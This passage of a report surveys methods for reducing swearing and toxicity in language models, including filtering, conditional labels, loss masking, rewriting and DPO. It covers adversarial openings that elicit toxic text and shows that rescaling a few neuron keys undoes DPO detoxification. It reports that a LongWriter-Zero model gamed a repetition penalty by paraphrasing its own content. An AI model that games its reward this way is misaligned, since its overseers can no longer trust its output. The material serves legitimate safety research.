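But such a model has no general knowledge and can't write a convincing dockworker or a story about a bankruptcy. Its stories are also short, so they don't show whether a narrow corpus would keep a model on its subject for 5,000 words. The corpus came from larger models trained on web text, so it reproduces their habits, except for the coarse language. The method is better suited to a program that writes bedtime stories than to a general assistant.

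### Current practice

Most developers reveal little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to removing harmful content, including site blocklists, word lists and toxicity classifiers. They found no mention of any approach in the reports on several well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and newer reports tended to give only general descriptions.

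The Beam report is detailed about filtering for quality. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. The English portion outside technical subjects then shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after the removal of near-duplicates, 14.9 trillion after simple rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. To choose the rules, the developers had a model score sample documents from 0 to 4 and calculated each filter's efficiency:

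$$e = \frac{\text{average score of the text kept} - \text{average score of all the text}}{\text{share of tokens removed}}$$

If a filter raises the average quality score from 1.5 to 1.7 by removing 20% of the tokens, its efficiency is 1. If it removes 40% to get the same improvement, its efficiency is 0.5. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Developers could also compare filters for coarse language this way by having the judge score coarseness instead of quality.

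Reflection AI also tested its quality classifier on a small set of deliberately difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. A classifier that rates writing as bad because its subject is unpleasant would remove serious fiction and journalism along with the spam.

The report is much less specific about safety. It says that automatic filters removed "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or otherwise explicit material, and removed or masked sensitive personal data. It doesn't specify the classifier, the threshold or the amount removed, so outsiders can't tell whether a novel with a few swear words would have stayed in the corpus. The company plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm, and after pretraining it also trained Beam to refuse harmful requests.

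## Training on coarse text without learning to write it

Developers can keep a coarse passage in the corpus, rather than filter it out, and change what the model learns from it. They can label the passage as coarse, adjust the loss to stop rewarding predictions of the coarse words, or rewrite the passage in milder language.

### Reasons to keep coarse text

A chat assistant needs to understand coarse language even if it never writes any. A user might paste an abusive message and ask how to reply, or ask for help finding the swear words in a manuscript. Strict filtering of the training text makes models worse at recognizing abuse, and Li and colleagues found that later training against toxicity worked better when the corpus had contained some toxic text.

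*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for harmful requests. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them further on mathematics problems. After the mathematics training, a model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. One pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%, probably because it had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it.

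Toxic text written by models is a poor substitute for toxic text written by people when training programs to rewrite such text politely. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compares programs trained on each. Those trained on human text scored 0.481 on a combined measure of quality, and those trained on model-written text scored up to 0.159 lower. The model-written text was less varied. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used "f\*\*\*ing" more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common toxic term in the human text.

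### Labels on sentences

In conditional training, the developer puts a label before a piece of text and then trains the model in the usual way. The loss stays the same, but the model learns different probabilities for text with different labels. Without labels, the chance of swearing after a passage c is an average over good and bad text:

$$P(\text{swearing}\mid c)=P(\text{good}\mid c)\,P(\text{swearing}\mid \text{good},c)+P(\text{bad}\mid c)\,P(\text{swearing}\mid \text{bad},c)$$

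Suppose 2% of training sentences have the "bad" label and half of those contain swearing, while 0.1% of the "good" sentences contain swearing that the classifier missed. Swearing then appears in 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, of all sentences. If the developer supplies the "good" label when the model writes, the rate falls to 0.1%. The model has still learned from the bad sentences, so a novelist who wants a dockworker to swear could in principle ask for the "bad" label.

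Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on base models with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. The classifier Detoxify scored every sentence for toxicity, and a program put a "good" or "bad" label before all but a random 1%. The cut-off score, about 0.0006, was so strict that many of the "bad" sentences were probably harmless.

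The researchers then took 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, with a "good" label at the start of each sample. They used Detoxify both to label the corpus and to score the output, so part of this thirteenfold drop may reflect the classifier's biases. The labels did not lower the model's performance on LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, but filtering the corpus with the same classifier did.

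Labels also reduced toxic text when the opening was chosen to provoke it. Korbak and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, to search for such openings. After ten rounds, the worst openings led to an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the standard model and 0.16 for the model trained with labels. Scores were still rising in the tenth round, so a longer search would probably have found worse openings.

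Using the labels from the start of pretraining reduced toxicity more than introducing them only for the last half or last tenth of the training text.

### Web addresses as labels

Sentence labels require running a classifier over the whole corpus. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, instead used a label that already comes with most web pages. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. The address is part of the model's input, but the loss covers only the document, so the model isn't trained to write addresses.

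For the last 10% of pretraining, MeCo leaves the addresses out. Without this step, the model does badly on text that has no address. It averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining and 56.7 for the full method. With MeCo, a model with 1.6 billion weights reached 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, while ordinary pretraining needed 240 billion.

Gao and colleagues measured toxicity with the same sampling settings and classifier as Korbak and colleagues, again using 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens. Putting Wikipedia's address at the start lowered the average toxicity score, even for an ordinary model that had never trained with addresses as labels. This is presumably because Wikipedia's address also appears in ordinary web text. The effect was larger with MeCo, and MeCo with the address was several times less toxic than the ordinary model without it.

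The address doesn't need to be meaningful. When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the average test score stayed at 56.7, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography" worked almost as well, at 56.6. Such descriptions might help keep a story on topic, but Gao and colleagues measured only test scores. Having a model write the descriptions took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as pretraining the model.

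### Whether a label lasts

A sample of 128 tokens is about a hundred words, so neither experiment shows whether a label at the start still has an effect thousands of tokens later.

There is some reason to doubt that a sentence label keeps guiding the model after the first sentence. During training, each label described a single sentence, and the next sentence usually had its own label. When the model wrote, the program supplied one "good" label and then blocked both labels, so every sentence after the first had no label. Only 1% of the training sentences had been unlabeled, and they were chosen at random, so they were as likely to be coarse as any others in the same context. A model that had learned this perfectly would get no guidance from the label after its first sentence, although the clean sentence it had just written would still make more clean text likely.

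An obvious remedy is to repeat the label. In a separate test on computer code, Korbak and colleagues let the model write a "good" label before each new line and removed the labels afterwards. They did not try this for toxicity. In a story, a label before each sentence would keep the nearest label no more than a sentence away.

MeCo's address describes a whole document, so its effect has a better chance of lasting. The training sequences were 8,192 tokens long, which gave the model some practice using an address that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. However, a few paragraphs usually reveal what kind of page they come from, and after that the address helps little with predicting the next token. It would be most useful after something unusual, such as a swear word in an encyclopedia article. Ideally, the model would treat the word as a quotation and return to neutral prose.

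Results from CTRL, the older model with source labels, suggest that this may not happen. Its Wikipedia label made little difference when the model was given half a sentence from an angry web page to continue. Gao and colleagues measured toxicity, but only without such openings.

It is therefore unknown whether a label at the start would still reduce swearing late in a long text. A developer could test this by generating 10,000-token texts with no label, a label at the start, or a label before every sentence, then comparing the rate of swearing in each successive thousand tokens.

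Labels can also fail in short text if the model links the unwanted behaviour to more than the label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion weights. They trained the model on documents describing the token as the sign of a special setting in which AI systems may behave unsafely. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

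The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had never learned what the token meant. But it gave such advice more often when instructions resembled those from the fine-tuning, even without the token. The method was also unreliable on a smaller model and a larger one. Inoculation prompting, a simpler approach that explicitly tells the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning and drops the instruction afterwards, did better. These experiments didn't test swearing, but a model trained on coarse text with a "bad" label might similarly write coarsely without the label if a scene resembles the text that used to follow it.

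### Leaving coarse words out of the loss

Instead of adding something to the input, a developer can change the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version SLUNG. A classifier marks each token as high-risk ($l_i=1$) or low-risk ($l_i=0$), and the loss for a document becomes

$$L=-\sum_i\Big[(1-l_i)\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})+l_i\,f(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

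where p is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. Low-risk tokens carry the usual penalty. For high-risk tokens, the masked variant sets f to 0, so they carry no penalty at all. The unlikelihood variant sets f to log(1 − p), which penalizes the model for expecting them.

| Probability given to a coarse word that comes next | Ordinary penalty | Masked | Unlikelihood |
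|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

In both variants, the coarse words stay in the model's context when it predicts what follows. For example, if Marta says "Shit, the lamp's out" in a training text and her brother tells her to mind her language, the model can learn that people object to swearing without being trained to produce it.

The masked variant might seem to leave the model free to swear, since nothing penalizes it for doing so. But the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, and training keeps raising those of the other words. Suppose that after a certain passage a share s of the next tokens in the corpus is coarse, and that the classifier catches a share r of those. The loss then counts only the remaining tokens, and it is lowest when the model gives coarse tokens a total probability of

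$$\frac{s(1-r)}{1-rs}$$

If the classifier catches 90% of coarse tokens, their probability falls from 1% to 0.1% in a mild passage and from 30% to 4% in a very coarse one. In theory, masking therefore reduces the probability of a second swear word by nearly the same proportion as the first. This calculation assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, which no real model does. Strict filtering, by contrast, was much less effective after a toxic opening than without one.

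### Tests on OLMo with Reddit posts

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, a base model whose makers had already filtered its corpus for toxic text. They repeated about the last four billion tokens of its pretraining and replaced some documents with Reddit posts that the filter had rejected. The posts contained about 212 million tokens. By the classifier's scores, 97 million were in harmless sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 34 million in definitely toxic ones.

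The masked variant excluded both possibly and definitely toxic sentences from the loss. The unlikelihood variant penalized only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones had made the model slightly worse.

The researchers measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activations and testing how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Ordinary training on the Reddit posts made the output much more toxic. The original OLMo produced the least toxic text but was worst at recognition, and training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve its recognition. Both SLUNG variants recognized toxicity better than the model with ordinary training and produced much less toxic text. The advantage remained after instruction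 tuning.

On harmless Reddit text, the unlikelihood variant had a perplexity of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked variant and 17.41 for ordinary training. Penalizing toxic posts seems to have made the model worse at predicting casual writing in general, which would matter for dialogue. The masked variant also handled increasing amounts of toxic text better.

None of these experiments tested long text. The models also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a swear word with a probability of 1% would never appear. With ordinary sampling, such a word could easily turn up somewhere in a novel. The results are better evidence of the models' most probable output than of rare lapses.

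In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. With masking, the model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training, and often wrote "he" or "she" instead. Fully correct answers fell from 28.2% to 20.8%. This suggests a drawback for writers, since a model that learned about swearing this way might be able to explain what a swear word means but still write dockers who never use it.

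Labels leave open the choice of whether the model writes coarse text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues see this as a weakness, because a model trained with labels has learned to write such text, and anyone who has the weights can get the model to produce it. Which method is better depends on whether the developer is making a general writing tool or one that should never swear.

### Filtering single tokens

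Developers can use the same masking to keep a model from learning a subject. *Surprise Masking* (2026), an overview and extension of such methods, mentions an experiment that left email signatures out of the loss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied the idea to medicine, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two treatments of medical tokens. Both left the tokens out of the loss, but one kept them in the model's input and the other replaced each with a placeholder.

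When the researchers used placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, it matched an ordinary model trained with about one thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens also did less damage to biology, a neighbouring subject.

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove an ability, while SLUNG is meant to preserve understanding, so the method that worked best for them may not suit someone who wants a model to recognize swearing. Placeholders would remove the words the model needs to read. Masking left more of the ability in place. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on medical text, those trained with masking needed roughly a quarter as much of it to catch up with an ordinary model as those trained with placeholders.

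Surprisingly, the models trained with placeholders were easier to teach to refuse medical questions. They refused them about twice as often as the ordinary model did, without refusing more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford explain that such a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder because an insult can consist entirely of words that also appear in harmless text. By this reasoning, a swear word should be easier to handle than an insult like "Even your mother is tired of you", but the researchers did not test either.

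Their tests also used short answers to health questions. Some of those answers had faults that would be serious in a longer text. When asked about bone cysts, one model got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". A model might also get stuck if its story reached a quarrel that it had never learned to write.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting changes the corpus itself but is meant to keep the information. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). They then ran two classifiers that needed less compute over the rest and used the higher of the two scores, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful pages.

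Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, adding an explanation of what was sensitive about them. The rewrites took twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, and its rewrite was a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which somebody refuses a harmful request, and some of those dialogues became articles on ethics. The rewritten pages alone came to about 100 billion tokens.

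Finally, the researchers put a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, until the tags made up 5% of the length. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the later training on mathematics. Each row from the third on adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% |
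| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With refusals | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| With warning tags | About 8% |

The refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points and the articles on ethics lowered it by 5.1, although according to the paper the articles brought the largest gain. The order of the steps may affect how much each one seems to contribute. The tags needed to be there from the start. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the models complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

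All the models refused nearly every harmful request before the training on mathematics, so the benefit was in how well the refusals persisted through later changes. These figures don't show how often any of the models swore, since swearing in a story is different from complying with a harmful request.

The tags suit long text because they recur throughout an unsafe passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens would contain about 250 of them, so the model never has to rely on a label far behind it. When the model writes, a search method can check at every step how likely a tag is to come next and drop the half of the candidate continuations where it is most likely. This check works the same way however long the text is, though Maini and colleagues did not test it on long stories. They also did not measure whether so many patient explanations in the corpus make a model's fiction sound like a lesson.

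### Rewriting toxic sentences

A narrower method changes the wording and tries to preserve the meaning. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed a model with three billion weights to rewrite toxic text in a milder form. Alongside it, they ran a small model that they had fine-tuned on toxic text. When the small model strongly favored a word, the program lowered that word's probability in the rewrite. The more the two models' predictions differed, the more words the program suppressed and the more strongly it suppressed them.

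The program produced several versions at different temperatures and kept the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=\lambda(1-t)+(1-\lambda)s$$

Here t is the toxicity score from Detoxify, s is the similarity in meaning to the original, and λ was 0.5. A version with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.89, so it beats one with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95, which scores 0.83.

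Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hate speech in this way and fine-tuned several base models on the rewritten text. For each test opening, they generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens. The table gives the results for the kinds of hate speech that the collection covered.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL before | After | LLaMA2-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one toxic continuation | 54% | 18% | 59% | 16% |
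| Perplexity of the output | 17.5 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Correct answers on an exam in many subjects | 31.8% | 30.8% | 40.9% | 38.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, but 0.42 is the result of the best rival methods, and the drop from the unmodified model is larger. Most of that drop seems to come from suppressing words that the toxic model was more likely to produce. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on text rewritten with instructions alone reduced the chance of toxic output only from 54% to 48%, while adding the suppression reduced it to 26%.

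Output quality fell considerably. The variety of word pairs dropped by about half in both models, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the output can become formulaic and lose its original tone, including sarcasm. Twenty tokens are too few to show how this would affect a story, but a model with less varied wording may be more likely to repeat itself over several pages.

The experiment also fine-tuned pretrained models on a rewritten collection of hate speech, which is very different from rewriting a whole web corpus before pretraining. In ordinary fiction, the method might change Marta's line to "Oh no, the lamp's out". Her brother's reply about her language would then make no sense unless the program rewrote that too. If the program made every coarse passage polite, the model would have no examples from which to learn what coarse language looks like.

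## Fine-tuning on chosen text and preferences

Filtering, labeling and rewriting a corpus happen before or during pretraining, which is expensive. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and needs much less text, so people who didn't build the model can do it too. They can train it further on clean or on-topic documents, on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers, with the training favoring the better answer in each pair. Developers usually use the last two methods for chat assistants.

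### Continued training on clean documents

Continued training starts from the model's existing weights and repeats the steps of pretraining on a smaller collection of documents that the developer chooses, such as polite articles or finished novels. The penalty at each token is calculated as before, so the model's probabilities move towards the proportions in the new collection.

In RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on clean or toxic documents. They also trained a version with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker before each document, then supplied the "non-toxic" marker when the model generated text. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 samples, each up to 20 tokens long, is toxic.

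| Model | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Trained further on clean documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further with labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Trained further on toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Clean documents helped most when the model had no prompt to continue. After a toxic prompt, it still produced toxic text more often than not, much like the models that DeepMind pretrained on strictly filtered text. The labels had little effect, perhaps because they were introduced so late in training. Korbak and colleagues got better results by using labels from the start of pretraining.

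Gehman and colleagues found 327 openings that led every model in the study, whatever the detoxification method, to produce at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9. GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest, but the difference between clean and toxic openings matters in any long generated text, because the model conditions on its own earlier output.

Training on clean text also makes models work less well for some users. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Albert Xu and colleagues, tested this training on GPT-2, along with several methods that act while the model writes. The treated models became worse at predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers also compared their continuations with those of ordinary GPT-2, and rated them worse in topicality, fluency and style when the opening was in African-American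 English. Detoxification therefore made the models more likely to drift off topic when the user wrote in this dialect. This is probably because the classifiers are biased against the dialect and leave very little of it in a collection of "clean" documents.

### Examples of good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a request with a good answer. The program puts both into the chat template and usually computes the penalty only on the answer. A request for a bedtime story about a lighthouse, for example, might be paired with a gentle story that ends with the lamp burning again. After thousands of such examples, the model gives higher probabilities to careful, relevant prose whenever the template appears.

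Fine-tuning on example answers trains the model only on good answers, so it doesn't directly penalize bad ones. A swear word becomes less likely only because other words become more likely. This may be why fine-tuning on example answers reduced toxicity less than fine-tuning on preferences did in the model that Li, Chen and colleagues had trained partly on 4chan.

Good examples also give the model no practice at recovering. In every example, the text so far is clean and on its subject, but in a real long answer the model may have to continue from its own digression about fishing permits. A developer could write examples that leave the subject and return to it, and count the penalty only on the return. Such examples might be worth writing, because in the two-state example of drift, raising the chance of returning improved the text far more than halving the chance of leaving.

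### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference learning uses two answers to the same request, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In the older method, developers first train a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score r. It learns from people's choices by assuming that the chance of preferring $y_w$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

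They then train the language model to earn a high score without moving too far from the original, or reference, model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away. For a request x, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted.

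Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the formula for people's choices, and taking the negative logarithm as the penalty, gives the loss for one pair:

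$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, which starts as a copy of the reference model, and ρ(y) is the probability that it produces the answer y divided by the probability that the reference model does.

Suppose an oar breaks in Marta's story, and the request is to write what she says next. The preferred answer is "Not now, of all times" and the rejected one is "Oh shit, not now". The reference model gives them probabilities of 2% and 4%. These figures are invented, and are much higher than a real model would give any whole sentence. The table uses a β of 0.1.

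| Stage | Clean sentence | Coarse sentence | Value inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 4% | 0 | 0.69 |
| A good result | 3% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| A worse result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

At the start, ρ equals one for both sentences, so the loss is log 2 whatever their probabilities are. In the second row, the clean sentence has become more likely and the coarse one less likely, as the developer wanted. In the last row, the loss is lower still, even though the clean sentence is only half as likely as it was at the start, because the loss depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other. Together, the two sentences have lost 4.9 percentage points of probability to other sentences, some of which could also be coarse. Some developers therefore add the ordinary prediction penalty on the preferred answer, which keeps its probability from falling.

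The choice of pairs matters more as answers get longer. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. If two 5,000-word stories are identical until a character swears on the last page of one, the terms before that point cancel, and training acts on the swear word and what follows it. If the stories differ throughout, the loss does not identify which difference led to the preference. The model may then learn to write shorter sentences even if the reader objected to only one word.

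### A reversed sign

Whether preference training improves a model depends on which text the labels mark as preferred. If someone swapped the labels in the example, the same loss would reward the model for making Marta swear.

Something similar happened at OpenAI with the older method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also affected the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the opening was. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found the problem only after the run finished.

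The accident shows that a preference signal can completely change what a model writes, even when the corpus stays the same. Someone reading a few samples during training could easily have caught it.

### A model that corrects its own text

Collecting pairs from people is slow, so Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had models produce their own. Their method, self-reflective detoxification, works in these steps:

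1. The model writes freely, then marks the expressions in its own output that it rates as toxic. The 50 most frequent become its "signal list".
2. The model writes continuations of new openings, and a program checks each new word against the list.
3. When a listed word appears, the same model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic. A harmless sentence stays.
4. The model rewrites a toxic sentence and continues from the new version. The program saves the original as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one.
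5. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

In the third step, a listed word only prompts a closer check, which avoids one weakness of word lists. This also saves computation, because most sentences never need the check.

The researchers used four small instruction-tuned models, with 20,000 openings from ToxiGen for training and 4,000 for testing. ToxiGen is a collection of mostly implicit hate speech written by a model. The table gives the share of outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, including results after DPO on ParaDetox, an existing set of pairs rewritten by people.

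| Model | Before | After ParaDetox | After self-correction | Perplexity before and after self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 1.85, 4.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 2.77, 3.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 5.38, 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% | 2.11, 4.82 |

Fine-tuning on self-corrected pairs worked better than fine-tuning on the human pairs from ParaDetox in every model. One reason may be that the self-corrected pairs came from the model's own mistakes, whereas the ParaDetox pairs are corrections of text written by people. Scores on a multi-subject exam stayed level or rose slightly. Perplexity rose in three of the four models, which Zhang and colleagues consider acceptable because the average stayed below 5.

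The worst outputs hardly improved, with the highest toxicity score falling from between 94% and 97% before training to between 90% and 92% after it. A lower average is useful for short answers, but a rare lapse is more likely to occur somewhere in a text as long as a novel.

At most 0.02% of the rewritten sentences in the training pairs were toxic, yet the tuned models produced toxic text in 8% to 21.5% of tests. While making the pairs, the model could check a sentence and replace it, but after training it had to write an acceptable sentence at the first attempt. The models therefore seem better at recognizing and repairing toxic text than at avoiding it.

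The test provides little evidence about swearing. ToxiGen's openings are mostly insulting generalizations about groups, often in polite words, and the researchers did not count swear words or test long stories. A natural way to adapt the method to swearing would be to build the pairs from a signal list of swear words.

### What DPO changes inside the model

A model that stops swearing may still be able to swear. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 Medium and about 25,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

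Part of each layer in such a model consists of thousands of units called neurons. A neuron has a key k, the pattern it responds to, and a value v, which it adds to the model's internal state. If x is the current state and f is a function that lets through mostly positive numbers, the neurons in a layer together add

$$\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Lee and colleagues found value vectors that pointed in a toxic direction. When they mapped these vectors to vocabulary, the most strongly promoted tokens were largely swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's average toxicity score on difficult openings from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal state so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely.

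As a simplified example, suppose that x · k for one of these neurons fell from 0.30 to 0.03 during training. The neuron now adds only a tenth as much of its swearing value. Multiplying its key by ten returns the product to 0.30, and the neuron works as before. Lee and colleagues scaled up a handful of keys in the real model in a similar way, and its toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction came from small changes in activity across many neurons, some of which had no strong connection with toxicity. That would make the training harder to undo by adjusting a few keys, though spreading a change across the network is not the same as deleting what it has learned.

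The formula for the ideal tuned model leads to the same conclusion, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive numbers. Any sentence the original could write therefore keeps a probability above zero. This helps novelists, since the model can still write a dockworker's dialogue on request, but it also means that further fine-tuning or an unusual context may bring coarse language back. Training on answers may leave the reasoning text largely unchanged, which would fit Connor Frank's summary, quoted by TechSpot, that models swear "mostly to themselves".

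### Training a model to swear

Fine-tuning a model on coarse wording can also change its other behavior. In 2025, one researcher took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to questions about random Wikipedia topics and had another model add frequent swear words without changing the facts. Two models then checked the results and removed any that insulted the reader or added anything else objectionable. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the remaining answers, about 2,000 in all, and a second copy on ordinary answers for comparison.

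The swearing and a rougher manner carried over to unrelated conversations. One answer to a user who mentioned being bored contained an insult and a demand for details. Other answers were selfish or politically extreme, and the text was often less coherent. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and considered 10 of them clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The comparison model produced no malicious answers.

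The researcher attributes the result to the model having learned to write like the kind of person who swears a lot. This is plausible because heavy swearing and hostility often occur together in web text, so training that makes one more likely may also make the other more likely. But the study tested only one small model and relied mostly on one person's judgment of the answers. The automatic judge had also given harmless answers lower scores just for their swearing, even after it was given new instructions to ignore swearing. Any study that uses a model to decide whether coarse text is also harmful could have the same problem.

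A developer who wants a model that can write fiction with coarse language should probably avoid training it to swear in every kind of answer. Examples in which only the characters swear, and only when the request calls for it, could teach the model to associate swearing with the scene.

### Stories and long outputs

Fine-tuning on stories makes a model more likely to write stories, but it doesn't necessarily keep those stories on their subject. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) compared the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories from the WritingPrompts forum, with an earlier model trained on the same forum but not pretrained on web text.

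One test measured how well each model connected a story with its prompt by comparing the story's probability after its real prompt and after nine others. GPT-2 gave the story the highest probability after the real prompt about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the older model and 10% for guessing. Since both models had trained on the stories, GPT-2's advantage probably came mostly from its pretraining. But GPT-2 was just as likely as the older model to repeat itself when the decoding rule favored the most probable words.

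A model fine-tuned on a story collection also learns the collection's language. For example, the text-adventure game AI Dungeon used a model fine-tuned on stories, some of them sexually explicit.

More recent work has focused on length. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why assistants that could read very long documents rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. They fine-tuned the same model on examples with answers of up to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest answers it then produced were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively, so the limit came from the examples and not from the context window.

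They then built 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words by having a model plan each text and write it one part at a time. After fine-tuning on these, a model with nine billion weights could write more than 10,000 words in a single answer. DPO improved it further. A judge model scored the texts on qualities such as relevance and coherence, so the researchers did not simply reward length. But it scored each text as a whole, which can hide topic drift.

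Longer output could make drift more visible. In the two-state example, the longer a text ran, the less likely it was to be on its subject. If a model learns to write texts five times as long but still leaves and returns to its subject at the same rates, more of its texts will end off subject.

*LongWriter-Zero* replaced example answers with rewards for length, writing quality and format. This avoids copying the habits of another model's long texts, but the model learned to reach the required length partly by repeating its content in slightly different words, which got past a penalty for exact repetition. Such padding may make a story unpleasant to read even if it stays on topic.

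These studies are good evidence that fine-tuning controls length, but much weaker evidence about topic drift, because none compares scores by position in the text before and after training. DPO could address drift directly with pairs of long stories that share an opening, where one stays on its subject and the other drifts from it. Both stories would need to be the same length, or the model might just learn to stop early.

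### Swearing in ChatGPT

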